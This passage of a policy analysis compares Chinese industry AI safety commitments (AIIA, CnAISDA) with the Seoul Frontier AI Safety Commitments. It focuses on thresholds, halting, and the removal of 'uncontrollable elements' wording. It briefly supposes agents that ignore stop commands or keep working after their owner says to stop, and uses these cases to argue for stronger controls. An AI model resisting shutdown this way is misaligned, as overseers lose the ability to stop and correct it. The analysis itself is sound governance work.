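The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and the state-owned China Mobile. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices between them, on topics such as safety team structure, risk baselines, attack testing methods and emergency plans.

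The 18 companies published 43 practices, an average of about 2.4 each, for six promises. If each practice concerned one promise, the average company gave examples for fewer than half of the promises it had signed. A single practice may cover several promises, and the companies did not have to publish any of this. But a description of a safety team gives outsiders little information about what the team found.

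The sixth promise matters most for loss of control. In the 2024 English text, companies promise to assess risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The text does not define the phrase, and companies commit only to doing research. But the promise put controllability into a document that companies signed, a year before CAICT itself warned of loss of control.

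Seven months later, on 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented the China AI Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They presented it as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The text, which Secrss reposted in Chinese and English, adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation and rewrites the sixth. Companies should now study how people might misuse (滥用) AI in frontier fields and prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Agents, robots and uncontrollable elements no longer appear.

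CAICT presented the new wording as an addition on frontier risks. It does add coverage of misuse, such as help with weapons, but it is a step back on control, because a system can escape its operators without anyone misusing it. CAICT gave no reason for the change. It may have wanted to match the concern with terrorism and weapons in international diplomacy, where governments agree more easily about malicious people than about dangerous AI systems. Companies that signed in 2024 had already made the older promise.

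### Baselines in Beijing and thresholds in Seoul

A natural comparison is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed in May 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the companies agreed to assess risks before and during training and at deployment. According to the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they also committed "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

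| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | CnAISDA framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Thresholds | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | The same |
| If the risk stays too high | In the extreme, no development or deployment | A process for responding, with no duty to halt | The same |
| When companies test | Before and during training, and at deployment | Before a release or update | The same |
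| Agents beyond control | Covered only through general limits on severe risk | Research on "uncontrollable elements" | No mention |
| Companies | 16 at first, 20 by September 2025 | 17 at first, 22 by January 2026 | No list of signatories in the text |

A baseline and a threshold can be the same number, but they have different consequences when a model fails to meet it. Suppose a company decides that an agent may ignore a stop command in at most 5 of 1,000 trials, and a new agent ignores it in 8. A Seoul signatory that has set this limit as its threshold must lower the figure or keep the agent off the market, and if nothing works, it must stop developing the agent. An AIIA signatory must have a procedure for handling the problem. It could follow that procedure, decide that 10 in 1,000 better fits its "actual needs" (实际需求), and release the agent without breaking its commitment.

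The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and when companies made them, the limits they promised to obey did not yet exist. Companies left the thresholds to a later summit in France, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time.

CAICT had described the stricter terms accurately in its AI Risk Governance Report of December 2024. Its January 2026 report leaves out both the thresholds and the pause, and describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to develop models responsibly and complete specified tests before release. Described this way, the Seoul and AIIA commitments seem to require almost the same thing. CAICT may have left the stricter terms out only for lack of space. Elsewhere in the 2026 report, it advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI, which by its account deploys only models of medium risk or below. But CAICT hasn't included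 such a limit in the commitments it asks companies to sign.

### The case for leaving it to industry

CAICT gave three reasons in 2024 why industry should take a larger part in managing AI risk:

- **Speed.** Laws take a long time to write. Two years earlier the big advances had been in language and multimodal models, and by 2024 they were in agents and robots. Industry standards and technical tools can change faster.
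- **Borders.** An open-source model with a flaw spreads to many countries at once, and no government can enforce its rules everywhere. Industry bodies can test models together across borders.
- **Long supply chains.** One company supplies data, another trains the model and a third builds the product. Industry bodies can bring them together and pass information between them.

CAICT intended this work to complement government regulation, not replace it. Speed is a good argument for letting industry write the tests. CAICT's coding tests, for example, contain more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and cover a danger that few regulators could have specified in a law. Speed is a much weaker argument for letting each company decide whether a failed test matters. A government could require companies to pass a test and let a technical body set its contents and update them every year.

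Chinese content rules already work partly in this way, since companies must assess their services and file with the regulator. A company that ignores its AIIA promise to test content is therefore still bound by the law. No comparable rule covers "uncontrollable elements", so testing for them depends entirely on the voluntary promise, which is vaguest in this area.

Outside observers have generally welcomed the commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw Chinese companies moving towards their Western competitors. AI Frontiers goes further, finding that the AIIA text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. This is fair for safety teams, attack testing and transparency, but it overstates the similarity on thresholds and halting, the parts of the Seoul commitments that would cost a company money.

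AI Frontiers also provides evidence in AIIA's favour, perhaps unintentionally. It reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The Seoul commitments were more strongly worded but had not yet led to stronger action, while AIIA could at least point to 43 published practices. AI Frontiers' remark that DeepSeek was missing from the "second round" of commitments in July 2025 carries less weight, because that framework is a statement by members of CnAISDA and its published text lists no companies.

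Someone would have to check the companies' promises. CnAISDA could not, because it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers. CAICT accepts that checks are necessary and suggests that outside testers and trial environments could confirm whether companies' disclosures are true. CAICT would be an obvious choice to do the checking, although it also runs the alliance that collects the promises and sells evaluations to the industry.

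CAICT is leading work on a standard for how well organisations manage the risks of AI systems (《人工智能 安全治理 系统风险管理能力要求》), which could make such checks easier. The draft covers a company's organisation, its procedures and its measures against risk. In January 2026 CAICT described it as a project it had started, not as a finished standard. An auditor could use it to confirm that a company has a safety team, a risk register and an emergency plan. The auditor would need a separate test to find out whether the company's agents stop when someone tells them to.

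CAICT is also building a database to which security companies and independent hackers can report AI vulnerabilities. A password that anyone can guess clearly belongs in it, but it is less clear where someone would report an agent that had good security and kept working after its owner told it to stop.
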